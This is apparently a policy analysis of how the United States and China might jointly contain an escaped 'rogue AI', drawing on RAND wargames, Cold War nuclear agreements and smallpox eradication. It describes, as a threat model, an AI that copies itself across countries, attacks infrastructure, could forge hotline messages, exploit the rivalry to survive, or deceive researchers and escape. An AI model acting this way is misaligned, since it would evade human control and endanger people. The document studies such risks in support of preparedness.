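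Vermeer considers AI programs relatively more likely to work, though still speculative. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Others would find the rogue AI and delete it. To succeed, they might need so much independence that people could lose control of them too.

These programs would also bring back the problem of attribution. To remove the rogue AI from machines in China, an American program would have to break into those machines. Chinese investigators might mistake it for the rogue AI, or for an American cyberattack launched under cover of the crisis. The United States could release the program without asking anyone, but telling China first how to recognise it would be much safer.

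Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that countries should plan together before a crisis so that each can act quickly on its own territory and none has to attempt a global solution alone. This supports the premises that neither the United States nor China can contain a rogue AI alone and that they must prepare together. But Vermeer considers only the worst case, in which the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the AI were still running only in two data centres in Virginia, American officials could cut the power without China's help.

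### Would American officials prepare with China?

Joint planning requires both governments to want it before an AI has attacked anyone. Another RAND exercise suggests that American officials would disagree about whether to plan with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In the first turn, players learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support.

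Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an important advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

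In the cyberattack exercise, players in every run wanted to work with China once they knew a rogue AI was attacking them. In *Two Moonshots*, where the danger was still uncertain, only some players favoured an understanding with China. This suggests that rivalry may be more likely to prevent joint preparation than to make officials refuse to cooperate during a crisis.

The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ in more than timing. *Two Moonshots* introduces China as a competitor in the first briefing and gives the two countries no common enemy. Different instructions might have produced more support for cooperation. Both exercises also leave out the Chinese side of the decision. Chinese officials who heard that an American AI company wanted state support might become more determined to race.

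Even so, the *Two Moonshots* players were closer to the position of governments before a crisis. The players who asked for a back channel to Beijing had just heard that a rogue AI was taking over factories. Real officials would have to set one up without that evidence, while colleagues argued that falling behind China was the greater danger.

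## Soviet–American cooperation against shared nuclear dangers

American officials who wanted to plan with China before a crisis could cite the Cold War as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union each regarded the other as its main enemy, yet they set up a direct line between their capitals, promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents and agreed on rules for their warships.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear dangers in two ways. They warned each other about their own weapons and forces, so that neither would mistake an accident for an attack. Less often, they tried to act together against a third country that was building nuclear weapons. A joint response to a rogue AI would require both warnings and joint action, and the Cold War record is much better for warnings.

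### Slow messages and the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no direct line to each other. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) recounts that one message from Khrushchev took more than 12 hours to process. A second message with harsher terms arrived before the Americans had answered the first, and they had to guess which one represented Khrushchev's position. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he announced it on Moscow radio, partly because a broadcast would reach Washington sooner than a diplomatic cable.

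The two governments opened a direct line in August 1963. According to Electrospaces' *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), it was a teletype link, which printed typed messages at the other end, and never the red telephone of popular culture. Fax machines replaced the teletype in 1988. Text is slower than speech, but it gives translators time to get the words right and leaders time to think before they answer.

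The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, contacted President Lyndon Johnson after Israel attacked Egypt. They exchanged about 20 messages during the six-day war. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken those aircraft for an American intervention against Egypt, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where they were going and why.

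Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. The hotline conveyed the threat quickly and clearly but did not make it less serious. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, but he also moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

In October 1973, during the next Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire Washington and Moscow had arranged. He sent his most alarming message the following evening through his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In it, he proposed that the two powers send troops to Egypt together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. American officials put their forces around the world on a higher alert without explaining it to Moscow first, because they wanted Soviet leaders to notice and worry.

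The hotline was therefore most useful when a government wanted to explain itself, as Johnson did about the *Liberty*. A government whose AI had escaped would often want to do the same, at least at first. But if it also wanted to deter its rival from exploiting the crisis, as the players in RAND's cyberattack exercise did, it might prefer to leave the rival uncertain.

### Reporting accidents and keeping warships apart

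The hotline was a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, distinguishes such measures from arms control because they do not limit what either side builds and include no means of enforcement. Two agreements of the early 1970s were more formal and legally binding, but they also placed no limits on either side's arsenal.

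The first was the Accidents Agreement of September 1971. By the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each government promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to use the hotline when a situation needed prompt clarification. Each also promised to notify the other of three kinds of event:

- An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. The government whose weapon it was also had to try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it.
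- The appearance of unidentified objects on its early-warning systems, or signs that someone was interfering with those systems, if this could create a risk of war.
- A planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country.

The duty to report interference is the most relevant to a rogue AI, which might tamper with a warning system before anyone knew the AI had escaped. The agreement did not require a government to know who was responsible before it reported the problem. This would be useful in an AI agreement, since attribution could take a week or more.

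The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships had been following, crowding and sometimes hitting each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Captains had to signal their intentions, and governments had to give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents that still occurred.

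### Evidence that the agreements worked

There is better evidence that the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations had improved in the 1970s for other reasons, which might explain part of the fall, but they were bad again by 1985. The agreement did not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there. Rules of this kind can prevent accidents between captains who want to avoid them, but they cannot settle disputes over each side's rights.

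Evidence that the Accidents Agreement worked is harder to find. In November 1979, a training exercise got into the American warning computers and looked like a full Soviet attack. Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter afterwards to complain about the danger. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and Moscow did not tell Washington. The incident became widely known only in the 1990s.

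Both alarms ended before leaders could have exchanged messages, so earlier notice might not have helped much. Still, the silence in 1983 shows why governments may be reluctant to report that a warning system has failed, since doing so reveals to a rival that the system is unreliable. A government that lost control of an AI would have even more to hide.

The 1971 agreement required notice of only some missile launches, but a 1988 agreement extended the practice to strategic ballistic missiles in general, as the U.S. Department of State explains. By then the two countries were setting up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital that exchange such notices. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that staff test the line by contacting each other every two hours. They concede that the centres' contribution to preventing war is hard to measure, but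 argue that the centres have proved their worth. The frequent tests at least ensure that somebody answers, whereas the United States could not count on an answer when it called Beijing about the suspected spy balloon in 2023.

### Kennedy asks for help against China in 1963

Warning a rival about your own missiles requires some honesty but rarely much sacrifice. Asking it to act against a third country is a bigger request. Kennedy asked the Soviet Union to act against China in July 1963, when China was a year or so from its first nuclear test.

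President Kennedy was more alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb than most of his experts were. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), which reconstructs the episode from declassified documents, reports that he feared a nuclear China would upset world politics to an intolerable degree. He also saw an opportunity, because China and the Soviet Union were quarrelling. The Soviets had ended their help for the Chinese programme without delivering the sample atomic bomb they had promised.

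In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman told Kennedy that the United States and the Soviet Union together could compel China to stop its nuclear program, if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities. At a White House meeting, William Foster, the director of the US arms control agency, agreed that China "could be handled" with Soviet help, even if it took "an accidental drop on their facilities", according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

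American military planners also thought Soviet help would matter a great deal. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed options against China, from propaganda to a tactical nuclear weapon. They considered it unrealistic for the United States to use open force alone, since China might retaliate and the war could spread. They thought China might quickly give in to air strikes instead of escalating if the Soviets cooperated.

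The Americans had little to offer Moscow in return. The Soviets objected to the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles that would give West Germany a say in their use. One Pentagon official argued that Moscow would never act against China unless Washington dropped or changed the plan. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving it up, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that the allies were too deeply involved.

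Harriman was in Moscow that July to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions of an attack as talk, but Burr and Richelson found that officials had ordered contingency plans for one.

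Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. He said he could not agree to isolate China while France also refused to sign the test ban. He played down the quarrel with Beijing and predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, arguing that countries without it shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson suggest that he also could not risk discussing action against another communist country. A Chinese delegation had just been in Moscow for bitter talks, and if news of a deal with the Americans had leaked, he would have lost credibility with communists everywhere.

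In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman admitted that he had pressed the subject of China whenever he could, without success. But he had noticed that Khrushchev was eager for as many countries as possible to sign the test ban, and he suspected that the aim was to leave China almost alone outside it. If so, Khrushchev was willing to pressure China through a general rule, but not to join the Americans in a plan that named China as its target.

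Johnson's advisers tried again in September 1964. Bundy asked Dobrynin for a private talk about the Chinese nuclear programme. Dobrynin replied that Chinese nuclear weapons were of no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. He said a Chinese test would have a psychological effect in Asia, but that this did not matter to his government. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October.

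The refusal may have been fortunate. China did not attack its neighbours under the protection of its bomb, as Kennedy had feared it would, and Burr and Richelson think that bombing its facilities would have done far more harm than good. A rival's refusal can block a mistake as well as a sensible plan. If one government asked the other for help against a rogue AI, it would therefore matter a lot whether the government asking was right about the danger.

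### Moscow asks about a strike in 1969

Six years later the roles had reversed. On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. More battles followed, and the Soviet Union alternated between offering to negotiate and hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

On 18 August, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer under diplomatic cover at the Soviet embassy, had lunch in Washington with William Stearman of the State Department. Davydov asked directly what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman was surprised and answered cautiously that Washington would view a major conflict with considerable concern and would want to stay out of it.

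American officials disagreed about what the question meant. The State Department took it as curiosity and put the chance of a Soviet strike at well under half. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly. Some officials saw advantages in a strike. One of Kissinger's staff wrote that a limited war between the two communist powers would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's bomb.

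The US government decided to remain neutral in public. According to Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), officials expected that supporting either China or the Soviet Union would damage relations with the other. They hoped to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons with Moscow. Kissinger wanted better relations with Beijing and looked for policies that were neutral but leaned slightly towards China.

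US officials also feared appearing to conspire with Moscow. Kissinger warned Nixon that the Soviets might be using their questions to create the impression that Washington was secretly involved in their plans. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) describes a meeting at which academic consultants similarly advised avoiding any sign of collusion.

On 27 August, the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe how they would react to a strike. He did not mention that the Soviets had asked the United States too. China had largely dismissed earlier threats on Soviet radio, but it took this report seriously. Its leaders ordered preparations for war and soon agreed to border talks. By mid-October, they feared a surprise attack under cover of those talks. They were so worried that Mao Zedong and others left Beijing,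 and China put its nuclear forces on full alert.

A 2010 Chinese article states that the United States went further and threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear war if it attacked China. Gerson finds no support for this in the American archives. The documents show that the US government refused to go along with a Soviet strike but did not promise to defend China.

It is also unclear how sincere the Soviet question was. Gerson thinks one purpose of these approaches was almost certainly to frighten China when word of them reached Beijing. If so, Moscow got much of what it wanted from Helms, and the episode is weaker evidence of how states respond to a real request for joint action. The American reaction is still informative, because officials who took the request seriously wanted to keep their distance from it.

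The disclosure also shows a risk that Khrushchev avoided in 1963. A government that asks its rival for help against a third party has to reveal some of its plans, and the rival can pass them on. If Washington told Beijing that it would cut the power to certain data centres at midnight, a leak could give a rogue AI several hours to move.

### What China gained from the rivalry

China was weaker than either the United States or the Soviet Union, and hostile to both. If the two had agreed that China was too dangerous to be allowed nuclear weapons, it could have done little to stop them from acting. China came out of the crisis with its weapons intact and a better relationship with the United States.

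Each superpower worried that the other might cooperate with China against it. Allen Whiting, a leading American scholar of China, told Kissinger in August 1969 that the crisis offered an opening because China needed the United States to balance the Soviet Union. Nixon was already trying to reach Chinese leaders through Pakistan and Romania. In October he had Kissinger tell them, through Pakistan, that American destroyers would end their regular patrol of the Taiwan Strait. China answered by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters.

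Zhou Enlai, China's premier, followed a wedge strategy of his own. The CIA reported that he had signed a secret directive for a "limited flexible approach" to the United States to put Moscow off balance. Meanwhile, China negotiated with the Soviets, dropping its demand that they first admit the old border treaties were unequal. This made a Soviet attack less likely while Beijing looked for support elsewhere.

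The larger gains came later. Kissinger visited Beijing secretly in July 1971, and the People's Republic took China's seat at the United Nations that October, although Washington had tried to keep a place for Taiwan. Nixon went to China in February 1972, and in the joint communiqué the United States said its ultimate objective was to withdraw its forces from Taiwan. During the visit, Kissinger also gave Chinese officials American intelligence about Soviet forces.

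Nixon could seek a new relationship with China without trusting Mao. He only had to believe that China and the Soviet Union were real enemies, and the fighting on their border was good evidence of that. Kennedy had wanted to stop China's nuclear program, but the program later made China more useful to Nixon. Burr and Richelson note that China's nuclear potential was one of his reasons for seeking the new relationship.

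This is a less dramatic way for a rogue AI to survive than the bargain Shulman described. A government might be slow to help its rival if it concluded that the AI was causing more trouble for the rival than for its own country, and it would not have to shelter the AI or believe its promises. Unlike China in 1969, however, a rogue AI could switch from attacking one country to attacking the other within hours, and its attacks on one would be weak evidence that it would leave the other alone.

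### The South African test site in 1977

The two superpowers acted against a third country in August 1977. Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He sent a similar letter to the British prime minister, James Callaghan. The site was at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where workers had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep.

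Carter told Brezhnev on 15 August, within about ten days of Brezhnev's first letter, that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report, according to *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a newspaper story in Papers Past. The United States seems to have had similar satellite pictures already. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that Washington did not tell Britain, its closest ally, until after Brezhnev had.

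Moscow may also have raised the alarm about a South African bomb to embarrass the Western governments that traded with Pretoria, as a conference against apartheid was about to open in Lagos. *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (Nonproarchive, 2023), a summary of a Foreign Office file, shows that British officials noticed the timing. They still treated the Soviet report as serious and coordinated their response with the Americans. Moscow's motives mattered less because satellites could confirm that the shafts existed.

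The Soviet Union had information but almost no influence in South Africa. The Western governments had diplomats there, and trade that South Africa wanted to keep. They demanded assurances from the South African government. In what the British file describes as a stormy meeting, the government denied that it was planning a test. South Africa then cancelled the test and dismantled the site.

South Africa continued its bomb programme. The state arms company took it over, and the enrichment plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978, according to the Nuclear Museum. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them around 1990, more because of changes in southern Africa and in its own government than because of the pressure of 1977. The two superpowers had agreed on a demand that was easy to verify from above, but they did not keep up enough pressure to stop the work going on indoors.

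For a rogue AI, this would be like agreeing to close one large data centre while copies of the AI kept running in smaller ones. A visible success could make matters worse if both governments then relaxed their efforts.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most lasting Soviet–American restraint on third countries was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968 and did not target any particular country. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a weapon by 1967 promise not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

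The superpowers had talked about such a treaty since the early 1960s. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Kennedy in October 1963, he acknowledged that the treaty would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate". Only three months earlier, Khrushchev had refused to discuss measures against China. A general rule let Moscow pressure China without openly siding with Washington against it.

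A plan for a multilateral NATO nuclear force blocked agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the United States dropped the plan in the mid-1960s. In August 1967, while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam, the two governments submitted identical drafts of most of the treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The invasion delayed American ratification, but the treaty entered into force in March 1970.

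Almost every country has since joined the treaty, although China and France waited until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left in 2003. The treaty probably also helped the superpowers cooperate over South Africa in 1977. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, suggests that the treaty's norm may have made it easier for them to put non-proliferation ahead of their other interests in southern Africa, even though South Africa had not signed.

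A comparable rule for AI might commit governments to disconnect any model running outside its developer's control, whichever country it came from. Beijing might find this easier to accept in advance than an urgent American request to shut down particular Chinese data centres. Under the nuclear treaty, however, the superpowers mainly had to restrain other countries and could keep their own arsenals, so neither lost much compared with the other. That would be hard to reproduce for AI, because rules to prevent or contain a rogue AI would have to apply first to American and Chinese laboratories.

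### Why the outcomes differed

The table compares the three occasions on which one superpower approached the other about a third country.

| | 1963 | 1969 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet Union |
| Third country | China | China | South Africa |
| Its value to the power that received the request | A communist ally that Moscow hoped to win back | A possible partner against Moscow | An anti-communist state, but an embarrassing one |
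| Action under discussion | Political pressure, perhaps force | A military strike | Diplomatic pressure |
| Evidence | Incomplete | China had already tested its weapons | Satellite pictures on both sides |
| Response | Refusal | Refusal and partial disclosure | Cooperation |

Alliances hindered cooperation on both sides in 1963. Khrushchev would have had to turn openly against a communist state, and Kennedy could have made the offer more attractive only by withdrawing a promise to his allies. By contrast, South Africa was largely isolated by 1977, and no superpower alliance depended on protecting it.

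A third country's usefulness against the rival superpower seems to have mattered most in China's case. In 1963 and 1964 Moscow saw a Chinese bomb as mainly an American problem. Some State Department experts argued the reverse, that a small Chinese arsenal could deter the Soviet Union without threatening the United States. By 1969 this argument had much more influence in Washington. American officials had seen China's nuclear programme as a danger that called for Soviet help, but came to see it as an asset against the Soviets, even though it had become more dangerous.

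South Africa also had some value for Washington as an opponent of Soviet influence in Africa. The Americans did not have to sacrifice this, because they asked South Africa only to cancel a nuclear test, which left its government and army intact. Acting against China was much more dangerous, and the danger grew with delay. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1963. By 1969 it had a few, and the State Department doubted that the Soviets could be sure of destroying them all. Similarly, if the US and China spent months arguing over how to respond to a rogue AI, the action under debate might become too dangerous to attempt before they agreed on it.

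The strength of the evidence explains why cooperation was quick in 1977, but it does not explain the refusals. Khrushchev knew without American photographs that China was building a bomb, because Soviet engineers had helped to start the programme. Poor evidence would have mattered more if he had agreed. American analysts believed that China would use plutonium and that a site at Baotou was producing it. In fact the first bomb used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the Americans thought was far from complete. Kennedy and a visiting Taiwanese general discussed sending several hundred commandos to Baotou, but even a successful raid would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

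Three cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, especially as most of the factors favored the same outcome in each case. But they suggest that a joint response to a rogue AI would be easiest if each government had its own evidence, the first steps required little of either, and neither could expect the other to suffer more from the AI. The last condition is the hardest to arrange, because it depends partly on what the AI chooses to attack.

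### Differences between nuclear weapons and a rogue AI

A rogue AI might have aims of its own, unlike nuclear weapons or smallpox, which the two powers also fought together. A missile could explode by accident, but it could not copy itself, forge a message on the hotline or offer to help one government against the other. The Accidents Agreement could require the government that owned a weapon to destroy it because the weapon was a single object in one place. If an American AI was running on Chinese machines, each government might regard the other as responsible for it.

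The third parties in the nuclear cases did have aims, but they were states with territory, people to protect and a reason to expect that restraint would keep them safe. Johnson could accept a Chinese bomb because American forces could deter China from using it. It is not clear what would deter a rogue AI that had copies in many countries and no population of its own. Khrushchev's refusal did little harm because the danger turned out to be tolerable, but the same refusal could be disastrous if the AI were as dangerous as the other government said.

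This also gives governments a stronger reason to cooperate than they had in the 1960s, when neither superpower expected China to destroy them both. If the United States and China both believed that a rogue AI could destroy them both, each would care much less about how useful it might be against the other. But they would have to believe this early, while the AI was still weak enough to stop and therefore still looked like something they could live with or use.

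The superpowers also had more time to reach agreements than a rogue AI might allow. They opened the hotline 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. The Accidents Agreement took another eight years. The United States and China can copy much of what these agreements contain, and they already have some crisis lines. But they have not had an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, which both governments recognised as a near disaster and survived. An AI accident serious enough to persuade them and small enough to contain might have the same effect, but they cannot count on having one before they need to respond to a rogue AI together.

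## Smallpox and COVID-19 as threats common to rival powers

A virus resembles Reagan's imagined aliens more closely than another country's nuclear bomb does, because it threatens both rivals and benefits neither. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The United States and China cooperated much less against COVID-19, even though they traded and did research together far more than the Cold War superpowers ever had.

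### The Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union eliminated it at home by 1936, but travellers kept bringing it back. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's official history, reports 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 and traces the imported infections to Afghanistan and Iran.

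In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, eradicate smallpox within ten years. He argued this would cost less than vaccinating people in every country indefinitely. The Soviet Union had boycotted the WHO for most of the previous decade, and the meeting was in Minneapolis, so Zhdanov tactfully opened with a letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Jenner, who discovered the vaccine. The Soviet government promised 25 million doses a year.

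The American delegation was unenthusiastic. Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Washington was already paying for much of a WHO campaign against malaria, which Moscow suspected was a way to gain influence in poor countries. The smallpox proposal was a Soviet attempt to take the lead. The WHO's members adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, but for several years the programme had only $100,000 to $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

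By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT. President Johnson also wanted to show that the United States could cooperate with other countries while the Vietnam War was damaging its reputation. In May 1965 he said the United States was ready to help end smallpox by 1975. The WHO's intensified programme began in January 1967 under Donald A. Henderson, an epidemiologist from the US government's Communicable Disease Center (CDC).

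Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year when the intensified programme began, so the nine-year delay after Zhdanov's proposal probably led to many deaths. Rivalry was only one reason for the delay. The WHO's leaders doubted that they could eradicate any disease, and the new needles that made vaccination easier were not yet available in 1958. Still, the two governments did not work together against the common danger until cooperation was also politically useful to Washington.

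### How the campaign succeeded

The original plan was to vaccinate nearly everyone in the affected countries. When this proved impractical, Henderson's staff concentrated on finding outbreaks early and vaccinating the people around them. Smallpox suited this method because nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, only people with symptoms spread it, and no animals carried it.

The Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, it gave more than 1.4 billion doses directly to other countries between 1958 and 1979, while the United States gave more than 190 million. The Soviet Union also provided over 60% of the 407 million doses that countries donated through the WHO from 1967. Manela puts the Soviet total at nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses used.

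International aid for the programme came to about $98 million between 1967 and 1979, roughly twice the WHO's original estimate. The money was hard to raise even when success was close. In February 1976 Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, and Henderson warned that he could not pay for the work there beyond April or May. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. An international commission certified that smallpox had been eradicated in December 1979, and the WHO's members accepted its conclusion in May 1980.

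### Why the superpowers could cooperate

The two governments did not have to invent a remedy or agree on which one to use. Jenner's smallpox vaccine dated from 1796, many countries had already used it to eliminate the disease, and a freeze-dried version survived tropical heat.

Cooperation was also cheap. *Smallpox Eradication*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, puts total US spending on the campaign at $32 million. The United States had been spending $15–20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, so it could recover its contribution about two years after it stopped vaccinating. The Soviet Union would no longer have to deal with imported cases. Neither had to give up a weapon, an ally or a technological lead, so neither had much reason to worry that the other would gain more. They could also keep competing for influence by sending vaccine or doctors to poor countries. An American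 official defended such health programmes by arguing that disease and poverty were the best breeding place for communism.

The WHO made it easier for each side to accept the other's help. It required donated vaccine to be tested, and a Dutch government laboratory agreed to examine samples as soon as they arrived, so countries did not have to take the donor's word for its quality. When some Soviet vaccine fell short, Henderson raised the matter privately, which avoided embarrassing Moscow. Manela argues that the WHO could also take credit that neither superpower would have given the other.

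Specialists on both sides handled most of the daily work, with little attention from political leaders. Soviet officials had objected to an American director because the Soviet Union had proposed eradication. But Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, later told Henderson that the Soviets had checked him out and would support him fully. The Moscow and Atlanta laboratories shared the advanced analysis of samples from the field.

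The two countries also had little need for joint operations. The United States supplied western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent much of its vaccine to Asia. Each could do something useful without having to coordinate its timing with the other.

### The Soviet smallpox weapon

While Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox, Soviet military scientists were developing it as a weapon. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) reports that a military institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, first worked on improving smallpox immunisation, then received orders in the 1960s to develop weapons from smallpox and other viruses. Its source for this is Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who defected to the United States in 1992. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), Alibek has also said that the programme deliberately chose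 an especially lethal strain from India.

In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a city on the Aral Sea, ten years after the Soviet Union's last outbreak. The first person to fall ill had been on a research ship that sailed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the military tested biological weapons. Ten people caught the disease and three died before quarantine and mass vaccination stopped the outbreak. International rules required the Soviet government to notify the WHO, but it did not, and the official report remained secret until a Kazakh scientist gave it to American researchers in 2001.

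Tucker and Zilinskas think a weapons test probably caused the outbreak, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain* cautions that historical documents do not describe an open-air smallpox test there in 1971. Soviet authorities certainly failed to report the outbreak, four years into a campaign that depended on countries reporting their cases. They often concealed epidemics to protect the country's image, so they might have hidden this one even without a weapons programme.

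The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972. It expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time, partly because of its rivalry with the United States. President Nixon had ended the offensive programme in 1969, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists the American programme was continuing. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

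Senior Soviet officials may have known better. Zilinskas also describes a domestic motive. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, saw that Soviet biology was falling behind and found that citing military uses was the best way to get money for genetic engineering. Former weapons scientists considered him the new programme's most influential advocate. A government can therefore exploit a common danger partly because its own experts and agencies benefit.

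Eradicating smallpox potentially made it more dangerous as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating and fewer people were immune. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) told the US Congress that the Soviet Union stockpiled dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. He also said that in the late 1980s he oversaw a plan to move the country's official virus collection from Moscow to Vektor, a weapons research institute in Siberia, to provide a cover story for military work there.

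The Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* recounts that Russia moved the collection to Vektor in 1994 without the WHO's prior approval. The move fits Alibek's account, but it could also have been innocent, because the Moscow institute had poor security and the country was in turmoil. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and he had ordered it to stop.

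The secret programme did not prevent the eradication of smallpox, because a virus in a freezer stays there unless people release it. A government might similarly help to shut down a rogue AI while keeping a copy of its weights to study or use against a rival. That would be much riskier, because the copy might deceive the people studying it or escape, and the rival would have reason to keep a copy too.

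### Secrecy and blame during COVID-19

The WHO estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic directly or indirectly caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and had to ask the Chinese government for details.

On 3 January 2020, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish information about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai sequenced the virus's genome two days later and informed the authorities. Other countries needed it to design tests and vaccines, but it became public only on 11 January, when Zhang let Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, put it online. Officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The Associated Press later found that China had held back the genome for more than a week after government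 laboratories decoded it. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

The United States had fewer people in China who might have learned of the outbreak early. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US CDC had reduced its staff there from about 47 to about 14 since President Trump took office in 2017. An American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency left in July 2019 and was not replaced.

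On 24 January Trump publicly thanked President Xi Jinping and praised China's transparency, but relations deteriorated as the virus spread in the United States. On 12 March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus" a few days later.

The WHO was soon part of the dispute. Its staff were trying to get more information from China without losing access, and critics thought they praised Beijing too much. According to CSIS, the United States accused the organisation of being "China-centric" and stopped funding it. At the UN Security Council, a US–China disagreement over whether to mention the WHO helped delay until July a resolution calling for ceasefires during the pandemic.

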